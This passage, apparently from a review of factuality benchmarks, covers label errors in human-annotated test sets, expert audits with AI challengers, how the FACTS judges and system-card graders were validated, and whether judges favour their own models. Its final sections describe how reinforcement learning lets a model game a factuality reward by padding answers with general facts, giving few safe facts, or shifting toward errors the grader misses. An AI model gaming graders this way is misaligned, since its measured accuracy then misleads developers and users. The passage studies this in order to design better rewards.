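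In a pilot, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation, without the text of either document. It flagged all 24 outdated answers but gave the right reason for only 11. Most tests score only the verdict and would have reported a catch rate of 100% instead of 46%. The difference almost vanished in the main test, where judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. Gemini flagged 43 of 48 outdated citations and gave the right reason for all 43, while Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 38 and gave the right reason for 37.

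Another judge in the pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B, caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, about as many as the leading models. But it also flagged 43 of 48 answers that cited the same documents on a date before their replacement, when the citation was correct. It gave the right reason for rejecting the outdated citations, but it seems to have objected to any old document without checking whether it had been replaced by the date of the answer. Shah and colleagues could see this only because they had paired every faulty answer with a correct one that differed in the date.

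Stated reasons also help to interpret objections to correct answers. When given both texts, Claude objected to 19 of 48 correct answers that cited the newer document, and Gemini objected to 22, but neither objected on the grounds that the document was out of date. Counting every objection would make both appear to raise false alarms on roughly two in five of these answers.

Even labels from an official index can be debatable. The index lists one standard as in force, although a newer document introduced a later version of the same protocol. All four judges in the main test flagged the older document, and Shah and colleagues accept that a reader could reasonably prefer the newer one.

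Models also gave wrong reasons for correct choices on Li and colleagues' 245 hard items. A separate model judged that the explanation identified the relevant error or difference for 83.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, but for only 44.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model.

### Labels assigned by people

Official records cover few of the statements that people want checked, so most test sets depend on annotators. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for mistakes in annotators' labels. They took 1,749 examples from 14 test sets: the eleven in LLM-AggreFact, SciFact, and two that require more complex reasoning, Hover and CoverBench. Each example pairs a document with a statement, labelled by whether the document supports it. They had already used a language model to remove statements that nobody could verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation",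 where it is unclear what "this" refers to.

Careful reading took about four minutes per example, so Seo and colleagues used models to find labels that might be wrong. Four language models judged every example, and at least one disagreed with the label on 40% of them. Another model then checked whether the explanations for the disagreements were complete, logical and well founded. This left 344 examples. Two members of the team read each of these, along with the disagreeing model's explanation.

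| Outcome | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original label wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| Original label right, model wrong | 68 | 3.9% |
| Not reviewed | 1,405 | 80.3% |

The 117 wrong labels were corrected, and the ambiguous examples were moved to a separate set called GrayFacts. The remaining 1,590 examples form ClearFacts. The published counts imply that most of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported".

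The ambiguous examples fall into several groups.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share of GrayFacts | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 38% | The document gives part of a name, and the statement gives the full name. |
| Linguistic | 30% | A key word has more than one meaning. |
| Knowledge | 20% | One text says "United" and the other "Red Devils". Only a reader who knows football will see that both mean Manchester United. |
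| Numerical | 10% | The document says 1000.3, and the statement says 1000. |
| Other | 3% | – |

Such cases have no single right answer without a rule about how much a reader may infer, and different test sets follow different rules.

Cleaning the labels changed the ranking of evaluators. The table shows macro-F1 for the five that ranked highest before cleaning, with their rank among the nine compared.

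| Evaluator | Original labels | ClearFacts | GrayFacts, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck's fall from second to fifth place makes the change look larger than it was, because it finished only half a point behind fourth. Its position relative to o1 changed more, from 0.7 points ahead to 4.2 points behind.

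The GrayFacts scores help to explain the change. o1 scored 9.4, far worse than random guessing, so its answers must have differed from the original labels on nearly all of these examples. Seo and colleagues suggest that the test sets treat unclear cases differently. A simpler explanation is that an example could enter GrayFacts only if the answer of at least one of the four screening models did not match its label, and o1 probably reasons much as those models do. The answers of MiniCheck, a small model trained for this one task, matched the original labels more often. Removing these examples therefore raised o1's score more than MiniCheck's.

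### When models choose which labels to check

The same selection can leave errors in the corrected labels, because nobody reviewed a wrong label if all four screening models agreed with it. Suppose a test set has 20 wrong labels and all four models agree with eight of them. The review can correct at most 12, and each correction moves a label toward at least one model's verdict. An evaluator that judges the other eight correctly still loses a point for each.

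This favors the models under test if language models tend to share their mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives some evidence that they do. In 84 cases where one evaluator was confident but wrong according to the label, three LLM judges made the same error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. The judges scored texts against written criteria, so the figure may not apply to factuality. The paper also considers the possibility that the criteria clearly point to one answer and the label gives another. When models agree with each other but not with the label, they may share a mistake or the label may be wrong.

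As precautions, Seo and colleagues had people make the final decision on each of the 344 examples and left the four screening models out of the ranking. The reviewers upheld the original label in 68 examples. However, the ranking includes some closely related models, such as o1, which comes from the same company as two of the screening models. The reviewers also read a model's argument against the label before deciding, but no argument for it, which may have influenced them.

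The 117 wrong labels are still good evidence that human labels contain many mistakes, but the new ranking is less certain. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed some wrong labels, though their preliminary experiments suggested only a few. They also warn that the combined 16% of wrong or ambiguous labels does not apply to the full test sets, because they had filtered and rebalanced the examples. Reviewing 200 randomly chosen examples from the 1,405 would help estimate how many wrong labels the screening missed, and would take about 27 hours with two readers.

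Other reviews of disputed labels have also found many mistakes. *TRUE* examined 80 examples where its three best metrics all disagreed with the label, and found annotation errors in 35. Huang and colleagues ran their evaluator, DeepFact-Eval, on 188 claims from SciFact, and it disagreed with 29 of the labels. In 12 of those cases, the evidence supplied with the label didn't justify it. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer is labelled "supported". The cited study found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but its figures for a rare mutation pointed to a higher risk.

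Experts reviewed 30 cases from ExpertQA in which DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the labels, without knowing which verdict came from which source. They sided with DeepFact-Eval in 28. Similar labeling errors may be one reason scores on the ExpertQA part of LLM-AggreFact have hardly improved, although the labels there concern grounding. All of these reviews began with disagreements, so they share the weakness of Seo and colleagues' method.

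### Labels that evaluators can challenge

Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Bench for research reports written by AI agents. These are especially hard to label because a report can contain hundreds of claims, and a single difficult claim can take hours to check. They recruited PhD students who had published in the relevant field. Each student wrote research questions in their own specialty, chose three of the resulting reports, and labeled about 40 sentences from each report. A sentence counts as supported only if every part of it is supported.

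A quarter of the items were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these tests contained a planted error modeled on mistakes that research agents make. For example, one altered sentence swapped the findings of two papers on antibiotic resistance. Another changed persistence from one of several factors in language learners' listening scores to the main factor. The students knew that some items were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

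Working alone, they judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Huang and colleagues then used a procedure they call audit-then-score:

1. Experts label all the claims. This is the first version of the benchmark.
2. An evaluator, the challenger, judges the same claims.
3. Wherever it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict with evidence and reasons.
4. An auditor, here the expert, compares the two arguments and changes the label only if the challenger's is stronger.
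5. The accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark.
6. The challenger receives its score against the new version.

The experts went through three such rounds, with a stronger challenger each time.

| Round | Challenger | Claims that needed expert work | Experts' accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 621 | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | about 86% |
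| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 90.9% |

The whole project took more than 400 hours of expert work, but on these claims the three audit rounds took only about a third of the experts' time. Auditing fewer disputes saves more time. In a simulation, experts who settled a random three quarters of the disputes in each round still reached 89.5%, while those who settled only a quarter reached 76.2%.

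### Did the experts do worse than a fixed answer?

Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 were false. Someone who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 83.9%, far above the experts' initial 60.8% and slightly above their score after the first audit.

The experts had no reason to use this strategy, though. They didn't know the mix, and only 27% of the claims without a planted error were unsupported, so answering "unsupported" every time would have made most of their real labels wrong. The share of planted errors they caught is a better test of their skill. Huang and colleagues don't report this separately, but the totals give a range. At first, the experts judged 87 hidden claims correctly. At most 23 of those were true claims, so they caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 planted errors, or 53% to 73%. After the third audit, they judged 130 correctly, so they caught between 89% and 100%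 of the errors.

The audits therefore helped the experts find planted errors. The totals are much less informative about the true claims, because they are consistent with any final pass rate from 43% to 100%.

The experts did more than copy the agents. In the first audit, SmolAgents was right on about 73% of the hidden claims, and the experts finished at 80.4%, better than either had done alone. Experts changed their label about 80% of the time when they were wrong and the agent was right, and kept it about 83% of the time when they were right and the agent was wrong. Some of the improvement may have come from rechecking the claims, since Huang and colleagues report no comparison with experts who did so without an agent's argument.

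### An evaluator that helped to revise its own test

Huang and colleagues then scored several evaluators against the final labels for all 621 claims. Every evaluator in the table used GPT-4.1. The catch rates and balanced accuracies are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | Catch rate | Pass rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
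| SAFE | 55.9% | 80% | 41% | 60% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 59% | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 22% | 99% | 60% |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 56% | 89% | 73% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 76% | 88% | 82% |

About 60% of the claims are supported, so an evaluator that accepted everything would have a higher accuracy than SAFE or FIRE. SAFE rejected most of the correct sentences, partly because a sentence failed if SAFE rejected any claim in it, which made sentences with several claims more likely to fail. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, accepted nearly everything. Its accuracy was 13 points higher than SAFE's, but its balanced accuracy was no higher.

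DeepFact-Eval's lead is large by either measure. It plans several searches, summarizes the documents it finds, asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out, and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. This costs about $1.16 per claim. Checking ten related claims together cuts the cost to 21 cents, but DeepFact-Eval then misses many more errors.

However, DeepFact-Eval had also challenged the labels in the second and third rounds. Each time an expert accepted one of its arguments, the label changed to match its answer, which may have raised its measured accuracy considerably. In the third round, 182 claims needed expert work, while the GPT-5 version of DeepFact-Eval, with an accuracy of 87.2%, disagrees with only 79 of the final labels. If all 182 were disputes over whether a claim was supported, the experts accepted about 100 of its challenges, and those label changes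 raised its accuracy from about 71% to 87%. The real effect was likely smaller, because some disputes were probably about whether a claim was "inconclusive" or "contradictory", which the final scoring treats as the same.

Such a rise is justified if the accepted arguments were right. The best evidence that most of them were right comes from the hidden claims, whose correct answers were fixed in advance. The experts' accuracy on these claims rose by about five points in the third round, and no other evaluator did better on them than DeepFact-Eval. Helping to revise the labels also didn't guarantee a high score, since SmolAgents, the challenger in the first round, reached only 68.8%. But SAFE, FIRE and GPT-Researcher were never challengers, so any of their correct verdicts that contradict the final labels still count as mistakes. This makes the size of DeepFact-Eval's lead less certain than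 its first place.

Huang and colleagues built in several safeguards:

- *Experts did not know how good each agent was.* Instructions told them that both the agents' verdicts and their own labels contained mistakes.
- *Experts checked the labels again about a month later.* They confirmed 99.3% of the hidden claims' answers and agreed with 92.7% of their own earlier decisions on the other claims. They could see the agents' arguments while doing so, which makes the second figure less independent than it sounds.
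- *Each set of changes produces a numbered version.* Anyone reporting a score has to name the version, and maintainers can rescore old verdicts against new labels.
- *A challenger has to earn an audit.* In future, only an evaluator that beats the current labels on the hidden claims will trigger one.

They plan to have agents do most future auditing, with experts stepping in once accumulated changes exceed 5% of the labels. In their trials, an agent that audited another agent's verdicts produced more accurate labels on the hidden claims than the audited agent had alone. If agents gradually shift the labels toward their own habits of judgment, the hidden claims should reveal it, but only for the kinds of error those claims contain. Only 23 of the hidden claims are true, so they would be slow to reveal that agents had begun to reject correct statements.

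## Evaluators behind leaderboards and in training

An evaluator's wrong verdicts do more harm when it is used for a leaderboard or in training, because they can change which model looks best or what a model learns to write. Yet developers often publish less about the accuracy of these evaluators than researchers do about experimental ones, and sometimes publish nothing.

### Checks on the FACTS judges

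The FACTS suite, which Google released in December 2025, ranks models by their average score across its four parts. Cheng and colleagues set up the judging separately for each part.

| Part | What models do | Judge | Published check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal | answer questions about an image | an unnamed model with a list of facts written by people | comparison with human labels |
| Parametric | answer from memory | Gemini 2.5 Pro, three verdicts per answer | comparison with a panel of three models |
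| Search | answer with a search engine | Gemini 2.0 Flash | none |
| Grounding v2 | answer from a supplied document | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | comparison with human labels |

The judges for Parametric and Search only compare short answers with known ones. For Parametric, Cheng and colleagues also tried a panel of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Grok 4, which ranked the models in the same order. This suggests the ranking doesn't depend much on the judge. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a third of the panel's verdicts, and the comparison can't detect mistakes that all three models share.

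The image questions are much harder to judge. For each of about 1,500 questions, annotators listed the relevant facts and marked some as essential. An answer counts as accurate only if the judge finds that it covers the essential facts and does not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. In one example, a model's description of a mural of letters covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature was in white on the mural, when the name appears in black below it.

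The table compares the judge's verdicts with human labels. "Flagged" means that the judge found the answer incomplete or contradictory.

| | Coverage | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 72.3 | 78.2 |
| Catch rate | 82.6% | 78.3% |
| Pass rate | 64.2% | 82.3% |
| Share of flagged answers that people also faulted | 64.6% | 63.4% |

More than a third of the answers that the judge marked as contradictory had no contradiction according to the human labels. This share would probably be lower for most models on the leaderboard, because they seem to contradict the facts more often than the answers in the validation sample did. The published rates imply that about 28% of those answers were contradictory.

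The pass rates also limit how high a model can score. If every answer were complete and free of contradictions, the judge would pass 64.2% for coverage and 82.3% for contradiction. About 53% would pass both checks if the judge's mistakes on the two checks were independent, so the top score of 46.9 may be closer to the maximum than it looks. The real maximum must be somewhat higher, though, because the judge passed 67.7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers for coverage, more than it should pass even if all of them were complete. Either the validation sample gave an inaccurate pass rate, or the judge is more lenient with some models' answers than with others'.

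The top three models on the image questions were Gemini 2.5 Pro with 46.9, Gemini 3 Pro with 46.1 and GPT-5 with 44.1, each with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. These margins don't include judge error. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the standard formula for sampling error gives 3.7 points on the 711 public questions and 3.4 on the 811 private ones. The published margin, 3.6, is about their average, so sampling error alone accounts for it.

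Such mistakes could easily change the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5 is about 43 questions, while the judge wrongly flags a contradiction in more than one in six answers that contain none. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better on coverage and GPT-5 on avoiding contradictions, so either model could come out ahead depending on how strictly the judge assesses each criterion.

### Why FACTS Grounding changed its judges

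The original version of FACTS Grounding used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. Cheng and colleagues replaced them with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and revised the prompt, because the new combinations agreed better with human ratings of 320 responses. They kept more than one judge because models tend to favor their own output.

The published figures imply that 68 of the 320 responses contained an ungrounded claim. The catch and pass rates below follow from those figures.

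| Judge | Version | Catch rate | Pass rate | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | old | 15% | 99% | 80.9% | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | old | 29% | 88% | 75.9% | 59.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | old | 28% | 79% | 67.8% | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | new | 49% | 83% | 75.9% | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | new | 68% | 73% | 71.6% | 65.2 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of all the combinations tested, although it caught only 10 of the 68 ungrounded responses. Cheng and colleagues would have kept it if they had selected judges by accuracy. They selected by macro-F1 instead, and the judges they chose catch far more errors.

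The new judges are still unreliable on single responses. At these rates, a model whose responses were all grounded would score about 78%, and one whose responses all contained an ungrounded claim would score about 42%. The best published score, 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is therefore near the top of this range. The 42% figure is uncertain because it is based on only 68 responses. A model can also score below it by giving evasive answers, which the judges are supposed to mark as failures.

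### Graders behind the laboratories' own figures

Developers publish factuality figures for new models in reports called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader with web access that extracts claims from ChatGPT's answers and checks them. People independently checked the extracted claims and agreed with the grader on 75% of them. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had.

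The 75% agreement rate is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say how many claims people checked or how it chose them. The grader marked only 4.5% to 12.9% of each model's claims as incorrect. If the checked claims were a typical sample, 25% disagreement would mean that the grader accepted, and people rejected, at least 12% of all claims. That doesn't fit well with a grader that finds more errors than people do, so the sample probably contained an unusually large share of difficult or flagged claims. The check also couldn't detect errors in statements the grader failed to extract.

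OpenAI based two of its main claims about GPT-5 on this grader: that gpt-5-thinking's rate of incorrect claims was 65% lower than o3's, and that gpt-5-main's was 26% lower than GPT-4o's. The underlying numbers are in OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
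| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The newer models also made 6% and 13% fewer correct claims per response. A response with fewer claims has fewer chances to contain a major error, so this may explain some of the improvement in the third column. It can't explain most of the improvement, because the share of responses with a major error fell by 78% and 44%.

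OpenAI used o3 to grade a second set of tests, with prompts from LongFact and FActScore. The o3 grader first listed the claims relevant to the prompt, then checked them online in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. The card reports no human check of this procedure.

OpenAI's newer reports give less detail about grading. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests models on conversations in which users had reported a factual error, and measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. The section doesn't describe the grader or mention any comparison with human verdicts. It explains that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use because the test collects cases that earlier models got wrong. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card from October, includes a test of the same name.

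Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the figures for Astra also changed on the day of its release. OpenAI's announcement first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that afternoon, the rates were 2% and 9.4%, and by the next day they had returned to the original values. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the original version and about a fifth in the changed one.

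OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the tools around it and the run. That variation is as large as Astra's whole hallucination rate. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card gives "barely any details" about the test and omits the number of items. Late changes did not surprise Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that builds benchmarks, because the model and the grading setup often change before a launch. He wants companies to state what has changed whenever they revise a score.

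According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview covers the short-question tests SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and ECLeKTic, the last of which is multilingual and based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. In its report on two later models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 when answering from memory. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower. To measure such a change, the grader has to distinguish between correct answers, incorrect answers and declined questions.

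### Do judges favor their own models?

Gemini models grade other Gemini models in FACTS, and o3 graded its own answers for the GPT-5 system card. A judge could be lenient toward its own model's answers, but a higher pass rate for those answers can't show this by itself, because they may just be better.

Selvam and Ghosh avoided this problem by comparing judges on the same answers. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered questions from passages containing a planted falsehood, and each judged its own answers and those of the other two. The main analysis covers the 275 questions for which the planted falsehood passed all the quality checks.

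The table shows the share of answers repeating the falsehood that each judge flagged.

| Judge | GPT's answers | Grok's answers | Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 78.1% | 81.6% | 83.2% |
| Grok | 77.8% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini | 86.4% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

For each answer, Selvam and Ghosh calculated:

difference = own model's verdict − average of the other two verdicts

A verdict counts as 1 if the judge flagged the answer and 0 otherwise. A negative average means that judges flag their own model's answers less often than the other judges do. Over all the answers that repeated the falsehood, the average was −0.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +1.7). The study therefore found no leniency toward a judge's own model on the planted errors, and any such effect is probably small.

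The averages for individual models are further from zero, at −3.8 points for GPT, −3.7 for Grok and +6.0 for Gemini, mostly because Gemini was the strictest judge of everyone's answers. Averaging over the three models largely cancels out these differences in strictness.

The result was different for answers that had avoided the planted falsehood. Judges flagged these 4.3 points less often when their own model had written them, and the interval (−6.6 to −2.0) excludes zero. Selvam and Ghosh attribute this to narrow labels rather than leniency. The labels covered only the planted falsehood, but 22 of the 25 flags that people reviewed were for another real error.

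This explanation is incomplete. The narrow labels affect all three judges of an answer equally, so they can't explain why one judge flags it less often. If most of the flags are right, a judge that raises fewer of them is missing real errors in its own model's answers. However, people reviewed 31 cases in which a judge had accepted such an answer and found no missed errors. A sample of that size can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 10%, so judges may still be slightly lenient toward unplanted errors.

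The study used one model from each company and asked for each verdict only once, but its results suggest that favoritism is a minor concern when a judge is given the source. On FACTS Parametric, leniency of about four points couldn't explain Gemini 3 Pro's lead of almost 18 points over Grok 4, the best model from another company. Leniency of that size could affect the ranking on the image questions, where less than three points separate the top three models.

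### How a model can raise its reward without becoming more accurate

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding answers that score well. When the score comes from a factuality evaluator, a common version works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. The evaluator gives each answer a score.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for that question.
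4. It adjusts the model so that answers like those above the average become more likely and answers like those below it become less likely.
5. It repeats the process with thousands of other questions.

The program uses only the scores, so any habit that raises them will become more common. Suppose the reward is factual precision and a model writes four answers about a little-known lawyer.

| Answer | True claims | False claims | Accepted / checked | Reward | Compared with average |
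|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 24 | 6 | 24 / 30 | 0.80 | −0.13 |
| Three safe facts | 3 | 0 | 3 / 3 | 1.00 | +0.07 |
| Detailed, plus 90 general facts about law | 114 | 6 | 114 / 120 | 0.95 | +0.02 |
| Detailed, with errors the evaluator tends to miss | 24 | 6 | 29 / 30 | 0.97 | +0.04 |

Training would discourage only the detailed answer and encourage the other three, although one of them gives the user very little information and two contain as many false claims as the detailed answer.

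In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025; not the group behind FELM) describe real cases of the first two shortcuts. Before using reinforcement learning, they had Llama 3.1 8B write ten answers to each question and trained it on the one with the highest precision. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

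In an early reinforcement learning experiment, a model responded to a question about who Leon Wildes was by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that details about his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but it hardly addressed the question. In principle, a model could achieve both by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in response to every question.

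The last shortcut in the table is harder to notice because it doesn't show in the score. Suppose an evaluator catches 90% of wrong dates but only 50% of wrong explanations. If a model makes ten errors of each kind per 100 claims, the evaluator flags 14 of the 20. If training shifts the mix to two wrong dates and 18 wrong explanations, it flags about 11, so the measured error rate falls even though the model still makes 20 errors. OpenAI's GPT-5 card mentions a related danger, that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward.

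### Countermeasures and their effect

Chen and colleagues designed a reward with three parts. If F is the number of supported claims and T is the number of claims checked, then:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

The first part is nearly the same as precision. The second rewards detail, with each additional fact adding less than the one before. In the third, B is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. This is meant to keep the model on topic. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

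An evaluator also has to be fast to be useful in training. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to less than five seconds by checking many claims at once.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of the three parts. The table gives averages over six test sets. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

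| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

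The model trained with the reward for precision and detail had the highest precision and the lowest win rate, so anyone choosing by factuality score alone would have picked the model with the least useful answers. Chen and colleagues found that its answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

Adding relevance to precision raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by less than two points. Chen and colleagues chose this combination for their main model, which therefore doesn't use the detail term. Giving detail a large weight brought the problem back, even with the relevance term.

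Rewarding precision alone did not make answers less detailed in this experiment, although Chen and colleagues warn that it can. The "+ 1" in the formula may be part of the reason detail did not drop. They added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also means that an answer with no errors earns 0.5 if it has one fact and 0.98 if it has 50.

They also tried a training method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. To keep the model from learning that shorter is better, they used only pairs in which the two answers were similar in length. Precision reached 67.8%, and the answers contained slightly more supported claims than the original model's. But the win rate fell to 37.8%, so controlling length did not keep the answers useful.

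Other researchers have combined factuality with different rewards. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds a reward for a correct final answer to the average factuality score of the reasoning steps. A model could still raise that average by inserting obviously true steps, but that wouldn't earn the reward for the final answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question in advance. It also rewards answers that people would probably prefer and penalizes excessive length.

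A length penalty can also change which model ranks first. OpenAI adjusts its HealthBench scores because longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points on the main version of the test. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest of the five scores in the GPT-6 Astra card, at 58.7, and Astra had 56.9. After it, Astra led with 58.3, and Terra had 57.0.

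It is unclear how much of the gain in Chen and colleagues' experiment reflects better accuracy. They used VeriScore for both training and testing, although with different underlying models. VeriScore treats a claim as unsupported when the search results are inconclusive, so the model may have learned partly to choose facts that are easy to find online. The true improvement would be larger than the measured 23 points if the evaluator's catch and pass rates had stayed the same, but they probably changed, because training favors whatever the evaluator accepts.

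Human checks could settle the question, but Chen and colleagues did none because of the cost, which they estimated at about $4 per answer. At that price, checking 200 answers each from the original and trained models would cost about $1,600.
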